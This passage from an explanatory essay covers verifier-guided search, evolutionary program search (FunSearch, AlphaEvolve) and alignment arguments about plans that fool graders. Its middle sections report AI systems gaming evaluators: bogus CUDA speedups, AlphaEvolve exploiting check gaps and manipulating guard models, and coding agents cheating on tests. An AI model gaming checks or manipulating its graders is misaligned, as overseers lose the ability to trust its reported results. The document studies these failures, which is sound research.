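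Across five benchmarks, QAlign's average accuracy was 57% higher than that of a single answer. Faria and Smith report that it also did better than best-of-n and majority voting with a general-purpose reward model. With more computation, QAlign gets closer to its fixed distribution, while best-of-n moves further from the original model. But the fixed distribution depends on the reward model, so if β is too small, QAlign will converge on overrated answers.

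### Scoring partial answers

A verifier that can score an unfinished answer lets a search drop bad attempts early, as AlphaProof does with partial proofs. But its mistakes can also be more harmful than those of a verifier that sees only complete answers. If a search keeps only the most promising attempts, and each of 20 steps has a 3% chance of discarding every attempt that could still succeed, these discards alone make the search fail 46% of the time.

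*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found this problem with two 7-billion-parameter models and two kinds of verifier. Guided search did better than repeated sampling when samples were few, but its advantage had shrunk by 16 samples, and it eventually did worse. Considering more candidates at each step didn't help and sometimes made results worse. The paper attributes this to verifiers that misranked candidates and discarded every valid path. The decline was steeper on harder problems and on problems unlike those in training, where guidance would be most useful.

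*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers that estimate the value of a partial answer, such as the chance that the model will complete it correctly. If these values were exact, a program could choose each token with probability proportional to the model's probability for that token times the value of the partial answer with the token added. Every answer would then be correct, and correct answers would appear in the same proportions as in the model's own output.

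Small errors can build up over a long answer. In one of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, a model writes a, b or c at random, and an answer is correct if it contains no c. If the verifier overrates every partial answer ending in a by 10%, a program guided by the verifier chooses a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The difference is hard to notice over 100 letters. Over 10,000, the program writes about 5,240 a's on average, while a typical correct answer has between 4,900 and 5,100, so the program's answers are all correct but almost never typical.

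A verifier can also detect a mistake one step late. It then rates all the possible next tokens equally when the program has to choose one, so it can't guide a program that never backtracks.

### Random backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, can delete the last token as well as add one. At each step, it stays put half the time, which keeps it from alternating forever between odd and even lengths. Otherwise, it chooses between these moves at random:

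- **Back:** Deleting the last token has a weight equal to the estimated value of the current partial answer.
- **Forward:** Adding a particular token has a weight equal to the model's probability for that token times the estimated value of the result.

Suppose the current partial answer has a value of 0.4, and the model is equally likely to add either of two tokens, each of which leads to a value of 0.1. The weight for going back is 0.4 and the total weight for going forward is 0.1, so when VGB moves, it goes back 80% of the time. If the values were exact, the current value would equal the average value of its continuations, and the two directions would be equally likely. VGB therefore tends to go back when a partial answer has a higher value than its continuations do on average. This also helps with a verifier that detects mistakes late.

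The randomness makes the verifier's errors cancel out. VGB moves to an overrated partial answer more often, but the same inflated value makes it more likely to backtrack before finishing. In the long run, VGB moves between any two neighbouring partial answers equally often in each direction. A complete answer has only one neighbour, so how often VGB reaches it depends on the model's probability of writing it and on its own value. If an exact check sets that value, complete answers appear in the right proportions even when the values of partial answers are wrong.

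Random moves let the search draw correct answers in the right proportions without accumulating the verifier's errors, if it backs up with the right probabilities. Information about which answers are good comes only from the verifier and the final check. To find just one correct answer, a systematic search that returns to untried branches would eventually succeed without random moves.

The guarantee requires the verifier's estimates to be within a constant factor of the true values, so the verifier can't assign zero to a partial answer that could still succeed. For an answer of H tokens, VGB then takes roughly H³ steps, including restarts. That is about a million steps for 100 tokens, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the a, b and c example, sampling whole answers until one had no c would take about 4 × 10^17 tries. The guarantee is weaker if the errors are small only on average or the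 final check is inexact.

In tests on balanced brackets, VGB combined accuracy and variety in a way that rival methods could not match with the same number of calls to the language model. When generating test cases for Python code, it matched the correct distribution of lengths better than a forward-only method did, but it did no better on the distribution of data types. To save time, each run stopped at the first complete answer, which can bias the results. Even with this shortcut, VGB generally needed more computing than simpler methods.

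## Evolutionary program search and the exploitation of evaluators

Evolutionary program search puts its best candidates back into the prompt so that a language model can try to improve on them, whereas best-of-n sampling discards every answer except the winner. Each candidate is a program, an automatic evaluator scores it, and the target is the set of programs that really do the task.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

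In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, and applied it to the cap set problem. The problem is to find the largest number of points that can be picked from a grid without any three in a line. The grid has three positions along each dimension, and lines wrap around its edges. In the card game Set, for example, each card is a point in four dimensions, and a cap set is a collection of cards that contains no valid set.

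FunSearch looked for a short function that gives each point a priority. A fixed program then added points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. The search started from a function that gave every point the same priority and repeated these steps:

1. FunSearch picks two earlier functions, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It puts them in a prompt in order of score, followed by the heading of a new version, and the language model writes the rest.
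3. The evaluator runs the new function and scores it by the size of the cap set it produces.
4. FunSearch stores the function unless it crashed, ran out of time or gave an invalid result.

To keep the functions varied, FunSearch divided them among separate populations called islands. Within each island, it chose parents with the softmax formula, at a temperature that fell as functions accumulated and then jumped back up. Every four hours, it emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each one with the best function from a randomly chosen surviving island.

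In the eight-dimensional grid of 6,561 points, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Only four of 140 runs found it, so a team that tried ten runs would have had about a 25% chance of success. A computer can check exactly that no three of the 512 points are in a line, so the randomness of the search wasted most of the runs but did not make the result wrong.

### AlphaEvolve and matrix multiplication

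Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe FunSearch's successor, which can edit much larger programs and gives the language model more information.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | one function of up to 20 lines | whole files of up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples | about a million | thousands |
| Time to evaluate a program | up to 20 minutes | up to hours |
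| Prompt | earlier programs | earlier programs, scores, feedback and instructions |

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. The usual method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement of this kind in 56 years. The saving compounds for large matrices, because a program can treat them as 4 × 4 arrangements of smaller ones. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, it can do this five times, which takes about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

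The search began with a standard optimization program and changed it substantially over 15 mutations. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached them, so a version could earn a better score before it broke any record. The evaluator also rounded the numbers in each solution to whole or half numbers to make sure the method was exact. Some mutations added random noise to the optimizer itself. The winning program includes this noise, but that doesn't prove the noise helped.

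### What the model, the population and the evaluator contribute

FunSearch's results did not depend much on which language model wrote the code, while AlphaEvolve did better with better models. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. On a fairly simple one, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but its price per token was 15 to 30 times lower, and beating the published record with it cost a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Mixing in a cheap model sometimes worked better than using only expensive ones, perhaps because the weaker model's output added variety.

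The benefit of the evolving population is less clear. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared several evolutionary systems with two simpler methods: sampling programs independently, and sampling them in sequence with earlier attempts in the prompt. In each of the four domains, at least one simple method matched or beat a purpose-built evolutionary system on the same budget. Design details can still matter, since *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports beating two other evolutionary systems on six of nine problems under matched conditions.

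In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of 100 iterations each, across four systems. In a typical mathematics run, the final program was only six edits away from the starting one, so most attempts did not contribute to it. About 30% of the lines that the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same line of descent. The most common type of edit adjusted numerical settings. The researchers also took programs from the middle of mathematics runs and gave a standard tuning method 24 tries at improving their settings. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run, so much of the later evolution apparently amounted to ordinary tuning.

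The evaluator has to reward partial progress. In one problem that Georgiev and colleagues studied, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. Searches were faster and more successful with a score based on the distances between cylinders than with a count of touching pairs, which gives no credit for near misses.

Designing such a score can be most of the work. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that guided AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

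Researchers have continued to set records this way. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used a system based on an open-source version of AlphaEvolve to search for grids that contain as many ones as possible without a forbidden pattern. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) lowered the upper limit on how fast the work of multiplying matrices has to grow with their size. AlphaEvolve rewrote an optimization program that took about five hours per run. A separate check using exact fractions then confirmed the result, ruling out rounding errors.

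### How an evaluator's mistakes spread

In an evolutionary search, a program that fools the evaluator becomes a parent and so affects later samples, which it would not do if samples were independent. Suppose an island has 100 groups of programs that score 10 and one faulty program with a false score of 15. At a temperature of 1, the softmax formula gives the faulty program about a 60% chance of being picked.

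FunSearch's resets would then spread the faulty program. Its island would always survive, and any emptied island might restart from a copy of the program. With ten islands, the program would take over all of them after about four resets on average, or 16 hours. FunSearch would also give the program to the language model as an example of success, and the model might extend whatever earned the false score.

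Selection can favour lucky candidates even when the evaluator has no loophole. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) evolved arrangements of small language models for writing code and scored them on 25 HumanEval problems during the search. The winner of one run solved 22 of the 25 and the winner of another solved 21, but the second did slightly better on the full set of 164. It solved 106 of those, or 65%, down from 84% during the search. The 25 problems may also have been easier than average, which would explain part of the drop.

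Pelleriti and colleagues found much larger reversals on programming contest problems, where public tests guide the search and different, private tests judge the result. Two of the four systems overfit to the public tests on at least 30% of the problems the researchers checked. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had improved.

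### When a reused verifier can be trusted

Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, explain why a verifier that is reliable on single queries can fail when a search queries it repeatedly. Even with independent samples, more tries give wrong candidates more chances to pass. Adaptation makes this worse, because a generator that receives the verifier's feedback can move towards candidates the verifier wrongly accepts, and a false positive rate measured on ordinary candidates then no longer applies.

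Their procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted candidates that are wrong. For a search that stops at its first acceptance, this is the chance of returning a wrong candidate. The generator may use the feedback in any way, but the procedure needs records of past runs in which someone has labelled the candidates right or wrong.

For each new candidate, the procedure uses the verifier's most recent scores to estimate L, how many times likelier those scores would be if the candidate were right than if it were wrong. It then compares the candidate with the N wrong candidates from the same round of past runs:

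E = (N + 1) × L(new) / (L(new) + sum of L for the N past wrong candidates)

If the new candidate is also wrong, nothing systematic distinguishes it from the other N, so E averages at most 1. E therefore reaches 20 by chance at most 5% of the time.

A search that considers many candidates must divide its allowance for error among them. If it divides the allowance equally over 100 rounds to keep the false discovery rate below 5%, it can accept a first candidate only if E is at least 2,000. E cannot exceed N + 1, so the search needs at least 1,999 labelled runs. Hegazy and colleagues use a second set of labelled runs to calculate how far they can relax the threshold without losing the guarantee.

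The guarantee applies only if the new run comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones. A developer who switches to a stronger model, which might find new loopholes, would need new labels. Labels can also be hard to obtain. In Hegazy and colleagues' protein design test, the verifier was a fast structure predictor, and the labels came from AlphaFold 3, a slower predictor that is itself only a stand-in for a laboratory experiment.

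### Programs that scored well without doing the task

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which rewrote common machine learning operations as faster programs for Nvidia chips. The system saved its optimized programs and combined parts of them into new ones. Sakana reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. But the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that some of the programs were bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation. One user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*.

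In a correction quoted by the news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana apologized, said that it had closed many of the loopholes and promised to revise its paper. It added that the system could "find other novel exploits in the benchmark's tasks". Selecting for speed makes any gap in the correctness check more dangerous, because a program that skips some of the work is likely to be among the fastest.

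Georgiev and colleagues describe a similar "cheating phenomenon" with AlphaEvolve. Some problems require a condition to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative, but their evaluators checked it at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited the gaps between those points. In another experiment, the evolved programs had to identify a hidden function by putting simple questions to a cheap language model that had access to it. The best programs ended up being those that got the model to reveal the answer fastest. The researchers closed this loophole by allowing only yes-or-no replies.

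Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, part of the documentation for AlphaEvolve, lists exploitation of the evaluator as a known risk. It advises users to check that the fixed parts of the code have not changed and to test winning programs on held-out data. Novikov and colleagues evolved a program that assigns computing jobs to Google's machines, then tested it on recent workloads that the search had not seen. It did well, so Google put it to use, and it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Held-out data loses its value if developers use it to choose among many runs, because it then becomes another reused verifier.

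### How often coding models exploit tests

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave coding agents contest problems in an environment where cheating was easy. They checked for cheating with held-out tests, a language model acting as a judge, and a check for changes to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the held-out tests added little. *EvilGenie* reports that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code cheated explicitly, and that both, along with Google's Gemini CLI, showed misaligned behaviour. All three ran on 2025 models.

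METR, which evaluates AI models, found unusually high rates of exploitation on a set of research engineering tasks. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often exploited the evaluation environment instead of doing the intended work. These rates depend on how easy it is to cheat in the environment, so they can't predict how often a model will cheat elsewhere.

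*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies repeated optimization more directly. It analyses thousands of attempts by three frontier models, in five agent configurations, to speed up programs for graphics chips and improve algorithms. The researchers also scored the programs on held-out tasks, which lets them detect when a program's score rises without real improvement.

### Accident or a model of the test?

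A program can exploit an evaluator by accident, like the programs that pass incomplete unit tests. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a way to tile square grids of every size with as few rectangles as possible, but scored its programs only on sizes that are perfect squares. One program was optimal for all the perfect-square sizes and unreliable for others. Selection is enough to explain this, because failing on other sizes never lowered a program's score.

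A logic puzzle from the same paper is harder to explain that way. The evolved program could ask three guards a total of two yes-or-no questions before opening one of three doors, which hid $0, $100 and $110. Cheap language models played the guards, some of whom had to lie. Opening a door at random earns $70 on average. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that would always find the $110 if the guards reasoned correctly, but they earned only $83 because the guard models made mistakes. Clearer wording raised this to $94.

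AlphaEvolve then generated notes that described the guard models as the weak point and included a proposal to attack the simulation instead of following its rules. Later programs manipulated the guards, and one program earned the full $110. The notes described the weakness before the programs fully exploited it, which is good evidence that the generator represented the test. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its code, and a model could exploit a test without writing a plan.

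Experiments could provide stronger evidence. Pelleriti and colleagues took the prompts behind 36 record-setting programs and ran each one ten more times. The models almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically earned 76% of the original score. Researchers could do the same with the prompt that first led to an exploit. If the exploit was a one-in-10,000 accident, ten new samples would have about a 0.1% chance of containing another. If the exploit recurred, they could remove all information about the evaluator from the prompt. A drop in the exploit's frequency would indicate that the model had been using that information.

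FunSearch's prompts contained little besides earlier programs, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues think its language model makes little use of context and serves mainly as a source of varied programs. AlphaEvolve's prompts can include evaluation results and a description of the problem. A capable model could use these to work out how the evaluator behaves. It is unclear from the published accounts of the CUDA Engineer whether its exploits began as accidents.

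How a search generates candidates affects which exploits it is likely to find. Blind variation will rarely produce a complicated exploit unless its parts raise the score on their own. A model that can predict how the evaluator will score a program can write the whole exploit at once. The agents in *EvilGenie* cheated without any evolving population.

Selection may still have played a part earlier, during training. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that models may have had chances to learn such strategies then. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small environment for studying how models learn them. A model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the test that checks its answer, and researchers can measure separately whether it passed the test and whether it solved the puzzle.

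## Searching over plans: can an output that defeats the goal pass the filter?

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) is a story about rejection sampling in which the candidates are possible futures. It describes an Outcome Pump, a time machine that resets time unless a stated condition comes true. Someone who sets it to "heads" and tosses a coin will see heads, because the machine resets every future with tails. The laws of physics supply the proposal distribution, and the user's condition is the verifier. The pump has no mind, so it can't twist anyone's words on purpose.

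It can also use a score. If it resets 99% of the futures with heads and 1% of those with tails, the odds of tails rise from 1:1 to 99:1.

In the story, a wheelchair user is outside a burning building with their mother trapped inside. The pump can't process language, so the user identifies her with a photo and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, which makes a reset very unlikely. The pump has a Regret Button that makes a reset almost certain, but a burning beam crushes the user before they can press it. Adding a rule against explosions leads to a future in which she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

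Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only if the device shares all the values behind it. In a 2024 note, he adds that the story is about how much information it takes to specify what people value, not about AI or whether a machine could understand those values.

The danger depends heavily on how likely each future was to begin with, which the story doesn't specify. Suppose firefighters would rescue the mother in one future in 100, and an explosion would throw her out in one in a million. If the pump only requires her to be outside, about one accepted future in 10,000 is an explosion. But if it scores distance so steeply that it keeps only one rescue in a billion and one explosion in 100, an explosion becomes 1,000 times as likely as a rescue. Requiring only that she be outside is also dangerous if no firefighters are nearby, because an explosion may then be the most likely way out.

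The time machine also breaks down if the condition is too unlikely. Like a false acceptance, a breakdown ends the search without the desired outcome. If the machine fails in one future in a trillion, a user who asks for something much rarer than that will almost always get a broken machine.

### Plans that fool the grader

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 against designing an AI to consider every possible plan and carry out the one with the highest score. If plans can be long and each step offers many options, some plans will score well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, suppose the AI is meant to make diamonds, and a panel of people scores each plan, with thousands of years to think. Some sequence of actions would probably impair the panel's judgment and lead it to score that plan far higher than any genuine plan for making diamonds.

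Choosing a plan that fools the grader is an extreme case of the winner's curse in best-of-n sampling. Turner argues that simple goals have the same problem. A sufficiently capable search for the highest-scoring way to plant flowers would also find plans that fool the grader, because the flaw is in the grader, not the goal.

A more capable grader may not solve the problem. Judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but Turner argues that this advantage can disappear when the plan's author knows how the grader works and writes the plan to exploit it.

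### A model with three kinds of plan

Turner's argument is about a search through all plans, but a real search examines a limited number. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is good, one in a million is target-opposed, and the rest are harmless misses. The verifier accepts every good plan and every target-opposed plan and rejects all the misses.

A search that stops at the first acceptance draws about 1,000 plans on average. The chance that the accepted plan is opposed is

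0.000001 / (0.001 + 0.000001) ≈ 0.1%

A longer search doesn't change this figure, but length matters when the search selects the top-scoring candidate, as in the disk-cleaning example. If opposed plans score highest, the search returns one whenever the n candidates include one, which has probability 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n.

| Maximum plans drawn | First acceptance: opposed | Top score: good | Top score: opposed |
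|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 63.2% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.1% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

Top-score selection does best at about 6,900 draws, where it returns a good plan 99.2% of the time. As the number of draws grows without limit, the chance of returning an opposed plan approaches 100%, however rare such plans are, provided the generator can produce them. In this model, Turner's conclusion holds for an exhaustive search but not for a search of a few thousand plans.

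Stopping at the first accepted plan isn't safe over many searches. If someone runs 1,000 searches and carries out every plan that passes, the chance that at least one is opposed to the goal is about 63%.

### How much selection can amplify a rare plan

The model assumes the worst about the scores, since the opposed plans always win. Even so, as with reward models, best-of-n multiplies the probability of any output by at most n, and the same limit holds for a whole class of outputs. Let b be the probability that a single draw belongs to some class of plans, such as the opposed ones. Best-of-n can return a member of the class only if at least one of the n draws belongs to it. The chance of that is no greater than the n separate chances added together:

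chance of returning a member ≤ b + b + … + b = nb

The proof doesn't use the scores, so it holds however flawed the verifier is. It also doesn't require the draws to be independent.

Threshold selection has a similar limit for independent draws. If the verifier accepts a share s of all draws, the search returns a member of the class with probability at most b/s. In the example, s is about 0.1%, so the limit is about 1,000 times b. A stricter threshold accepts fewer plans, which raises the limit.

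### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, proposed a search method that sets this multiplier in advance. Her quantilizer, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), starts with a base distribution of actions γ, such as the actions a person might take. It sorts them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their probabilities under γ. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. With q = 1 it imitates γ, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

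In the three-class model, the top 0.1% of the distribution contains all the opposed plans and nearly all the good ones. A 0.001-quantilizer therefore returns a good plan 99.9% of the time and an opposed one 0.1% of the time. At q = 0.00001, the chance of an opposed plan rises to 10%, and at q = 0.000001 it is 100%.

Taylor's safety guarantee follows from the multiplier. Suppose each action a has a hidden cost c(a), which is never negative and which the utility function leaves out. A quantilizer chooses each action with probability Q(a), which is at most γ(a)/q. Its expected cost is then

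Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a)

Even if nobody knows what the hidden harms are, a 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as sampling an action directly from γ, and a 0.01-quantilizer does at most 100 times as much.

Taylor also proves that no method with the same guarantee can achieve higher expected utility. If a method made some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ, a cost that fell only on that action would break the guarantee. A method that keeps the guarantee therefore does best by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as this limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

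MIRI gives the example of an AI told to reduce cancer rates, which could do so by increasing the rate of another fatal illness. A person would hardly ever do this, so a quantilizer that imitates people would rarely do it either. The same applies to building a maximizer and handing it the task, which might otherwise be an easy way to get a high score. If a person would build one in one out of a billion cases, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so in at most one out of ten million.

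The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution, and it covers only one decision at a time. Suppose an AI makes 20 yes-or-no decisions, and one exact sequence of answers causes a disaster. Coin tosses would produce that sequence about once in a million attempts. A 0.5-quantilizer can make each answer twice as likely, so applying it separately to all 20 decisions could produce the sequence every time. Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) extends the method to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that harms are independent, and in this example the harm comes from the combination of answers.

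Quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions already tend to have very good or very bad results. If a person's actions have an expected harm of 50 and an expected benefit of 60, a 0.01-quantilizer's expected harm could reach 5,000 without violating the guarantee, and the benefit may hardly grow.

One possible change, raised as a question in a 2023 post listed on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page, is to cut off the top of the distribution as well. In the three-class model, discarding the top 0.001% of plans would remove every opposed plan and fewer than 1% of the good ones. But this works only because the opposed plans have the highest scores. If their scores were spread evenly among the good plans' scores, the cut would remove only about 1% of the opposed plans.

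### Objections to quantilizers

Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) considers how to build a quantilizer in practice. A natural choice for γ is a language model trained on human writing and prompted to say how a good person would do the task. The quantilizer then samples many answers and picks from the best. Jermyn doubts that this improves much on the language model itself.

It is hard to be sure that γ is safe, because the model might imitate someone who wrongly believes they are good. Selection also increases danger along with ability. A single sample is about as capable as a random good person, who is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry. Sampling more answers can find the work of a brilliant biologist on their best day, but it can also find something equally rare under γ, such as the output of a deceptive AI pretending to be that biologist.

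Quantilizing also takes a lot of compute. A quantilizer provides log₂(1/q) bits of selection and needs roughly 1/q samples, so 20 bits require about a million samples. Jermyn expects that training a bigger model for longer would usually be more competitive.

A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other optimizers, not safer than the model they sample from, and that they make sense if the model is safe and the task needs little filtering. This seems right, and the three-class model is an example. A single sample there has a 0.1% chance of being good, while a 0.001-quantilizer succeeds 99.9% of the time.

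Another commenter noted that the guarantee requires a limit on the hidden harm an action can do. If an opposed plan does a billion units of harm and has a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn from γ, it adds 1,000 units to the expected harm of a draw. A 0.001-quantilizer could then do a million units of expected harm, even though it returns an opposed plan only 0.1% of the time. Jermyn is sceptical that anyone can find useful limits on the harm. LessWrong describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

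### Using fewer bits than a bad plan needs

The factor-of-n limit suggests a simple safety rule of using fewer selection bits than it takes to reach an opposed plan. In the three-class model, good plans take about 10 bits to reach and opposed plans about 20, so a search can stop between the two.

A search has to stay well below the limit to be unlikely to return an opposed plan. If opposed plans take m bits to find and the search uses k, the chance of returning one can be as high as about 2^(k − m) when k is well below m. With a margin (m − k) of 10 bits, this chance is at most about 0.1%. With a margin of one bit, a best-of-n search in which opposed plans always outscore the others returns one 39% of the time. Repeated searches also reduce the margin, because 1,000 searches give a rare plan as many chances to appear as one search 1,000 times as long.

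The greater difficulty is that nobody knows m. A developer could sample plans and have experts look for opposed ones. To be 95% confident that fewer than one plan in a million is opposed, the experts would have to review about three million plans without finding any. They would also have to recognize opposed plans, and the search is dangerous because such plans can get past a check. The result would apply only to the same generator, prompt and kind of task.

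### Do hard goals require dangerous plans?

A margin is useful only if good plans are much easier to find than opposed ones. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger (2023) argues that for very ambitious goals they aren't. He imagines picking a random plan, weighted by length, from all the plans anyone could write down that would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as a fast computer emulation of a human brain. He expects that carrying out such a plan would very probably kill everyone. In his view, the danger comes from the plans themselves, not from the AI that writes them being self-aware or acting as an agent.

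The usual reasoning is that most ways of achieving something very difficult involve acquiring a lot of resources and power, and that few of these ways respect everything people care about. A plan can succeed without protecting human interests.

Turner's *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026) replies that nobody can say what most successful plans are like without choosing a probability distribution over them. Weighting plans by length and rejecting the failures is one way an AI might choose a plan, but an AI averse to lying would choose differently. Turner accepts that the world determines which options exist. If safe plans are rarer or less likely to work, an AI that insists on safety will succeed less often. The size of this loss, which he calls the alignment tax, depends on the world, but whether an AI accepts the loss depends on how it makes decisions.

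A commenter defended Bensinger's approach with an analogy. Two containers of gas are connected by a sliding door. Almost no arrangement of the particles puts more than 55% of them on one side, which is a good explanation of why a person who closes the door won't trap that many. A device that tracked every particle and moved the door at the right moments could do it, but the explanation still holds for ordinary people. The commenter thinks that AI plans may or may not be like this, and that pointing out that a better distribution could exist doesn't settle the question.

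The three-class model helps show what the two sides disagree about. Throughout the table, the search uses the same verifier and stops at the first accepted candidate, and only the generator or the goal changes.

| Case | Good plans | Opposed plans | Average draws | Accepted plans that are opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 999 | 0.1% |
| Harder goal | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | about 1 million | 99.9% |
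| Harder goal, better generator | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | about 1 million | 0.1% |
| Generator that aims at passing | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 10 | 99% |

The second and third cases both need about 20 bits of selection but have opposite results, so strong selection alone doesn't make an accepted plan dangerous. The danger depends on whether opposed plans become rarer as good ones do. Bensinger's argument gives a reason to expect they won't if the generator knows little about what people want. Turner is right that a generator with more of this knowledge could be different, but he doesn't show that real ones would be. He acknowledges that training an AI hard for success might by default lead it to choose dangerous plans, partly because there are so many of them.

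Whether an output that defeats the goal can pass the filter depends on the kind of goal as well as its difficulty. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, but Bensinger's claim is about plans that change the world, and no such check exists for those plans.

### Generators of plausible plans

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, has compared the way people make plans to guided diffusion, a method for generating images. A diffusion model trained on real images starts with random noise and removes it in steps. A separate classifier, such as one that recognizes cats, steers each step towards a picture of a cat. The result usually looks like a cat because the diffusion model keeps the image realistic. Searching all possible images for the one the classifier scores highest as a cat would more likely produce a meaningless pattern.

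A similar contrast exists for text. Suppose someone wants a 600-token essay praising a company, and a classifier scores how positive each draft is. Choosing the best of five drafts from a language model will usually give a readable essay. Searching every possible text for the highest score might give the word "good" 600 times. Choosing from five drafts makes that text at most five times as likely as it is in a single draft, which is still extremely unlikely.

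This supports the view that a search over plausible plans can be much safer than a search over all plans, because in the model a generator of plausible plans has a low base rate of opposed ones. But a plausible plan can still be harmful, and a generator that understands the world better may propose clever bad plans more often, along with clever good ones. The factor-of-n limit also doesn't apply to guided diffusion, because the classifier changes the proposals at every step rather than only filtering finished candidates. Strong guidance could therefore push the result towards the classifier's mistakes.

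Another argument for optimism is that a sensible agent would consider the consequences of its method of choosing plans, as well as the consequences of each plan. It would predict that an exhaustive search for the highest score would find a plan that fools its own judgment, so it would stop earlier or search somewhere else.

In the three-class model, such an agent could take the first acceptable plan, which requires no knowledge of how common opposed plans are. This would limit the danger in the original case but not with the harder goal, where the first acceptable plan is almost always opposed. With that goal, the agent would have to rule out the dangerous parts of the search in advance, and critics reply that identifying those parts is already much of the problem. Running out of time to think also gives no protection by itself, because nothing ensures that the plans an agent skips are the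 bad ones.

### Generators that aim at passing

All these limits are relative to how often the generator produces opposed plans. If the generator searches for plans the verifier will accept, opposed plans may no longer be rare. In the last case in the table, one plan in ten is opposed, the search stops after about ten draws, and 99% of accepted plans are opposed. The factor-of-n limit still holds, but for best-of-10 it allows an opposed plan up to 100% of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer with this generator as its base distribution could also return one every time. Some coding models exploit their tests without any evolving population, so little selection may be needed to find an opposed plan that passes.

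Turner illustrates this danger with two imaginary children. One wants to work hard and behave well, and the other wants only to do what his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well. While she understands more than the second child does, the two children act alike. If he comes to understand her judgment better than she does, he can look for ways to earn a perfect rating without doing any work, which the first child has no reason to do.

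Researchers disagree about whether training produces the second kind of generator. Suppose an AI learns to collect diamonds from a verifier that overrates blue ones, and then finds a bucket of blue paint. Some argue that training will have taught the AI a lot about what the verifier rates highly, so a clever enough AI might paint the diamonds blue. Turner's side replies that training strengthens only what earned a reward at the time. If the AI never painted a diamond in training, it may have learned to want diamonds and not care how the verifier rates them. The answer probably depends on how much the verifier's mistakes affected the rewards during training, and on whether the AI could predict those mistakes.

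A developer wouldn't need millions of samples to test for such a generator. If one plan in ten were opposed, ten samples would include at least one opposed plan about 65% of the time. But the test depends on reviewers recognizing an opposed plan, and a generator that can predict their judgment may tend to produce plans they would approve.

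## Human thinking as noisy generation and selection

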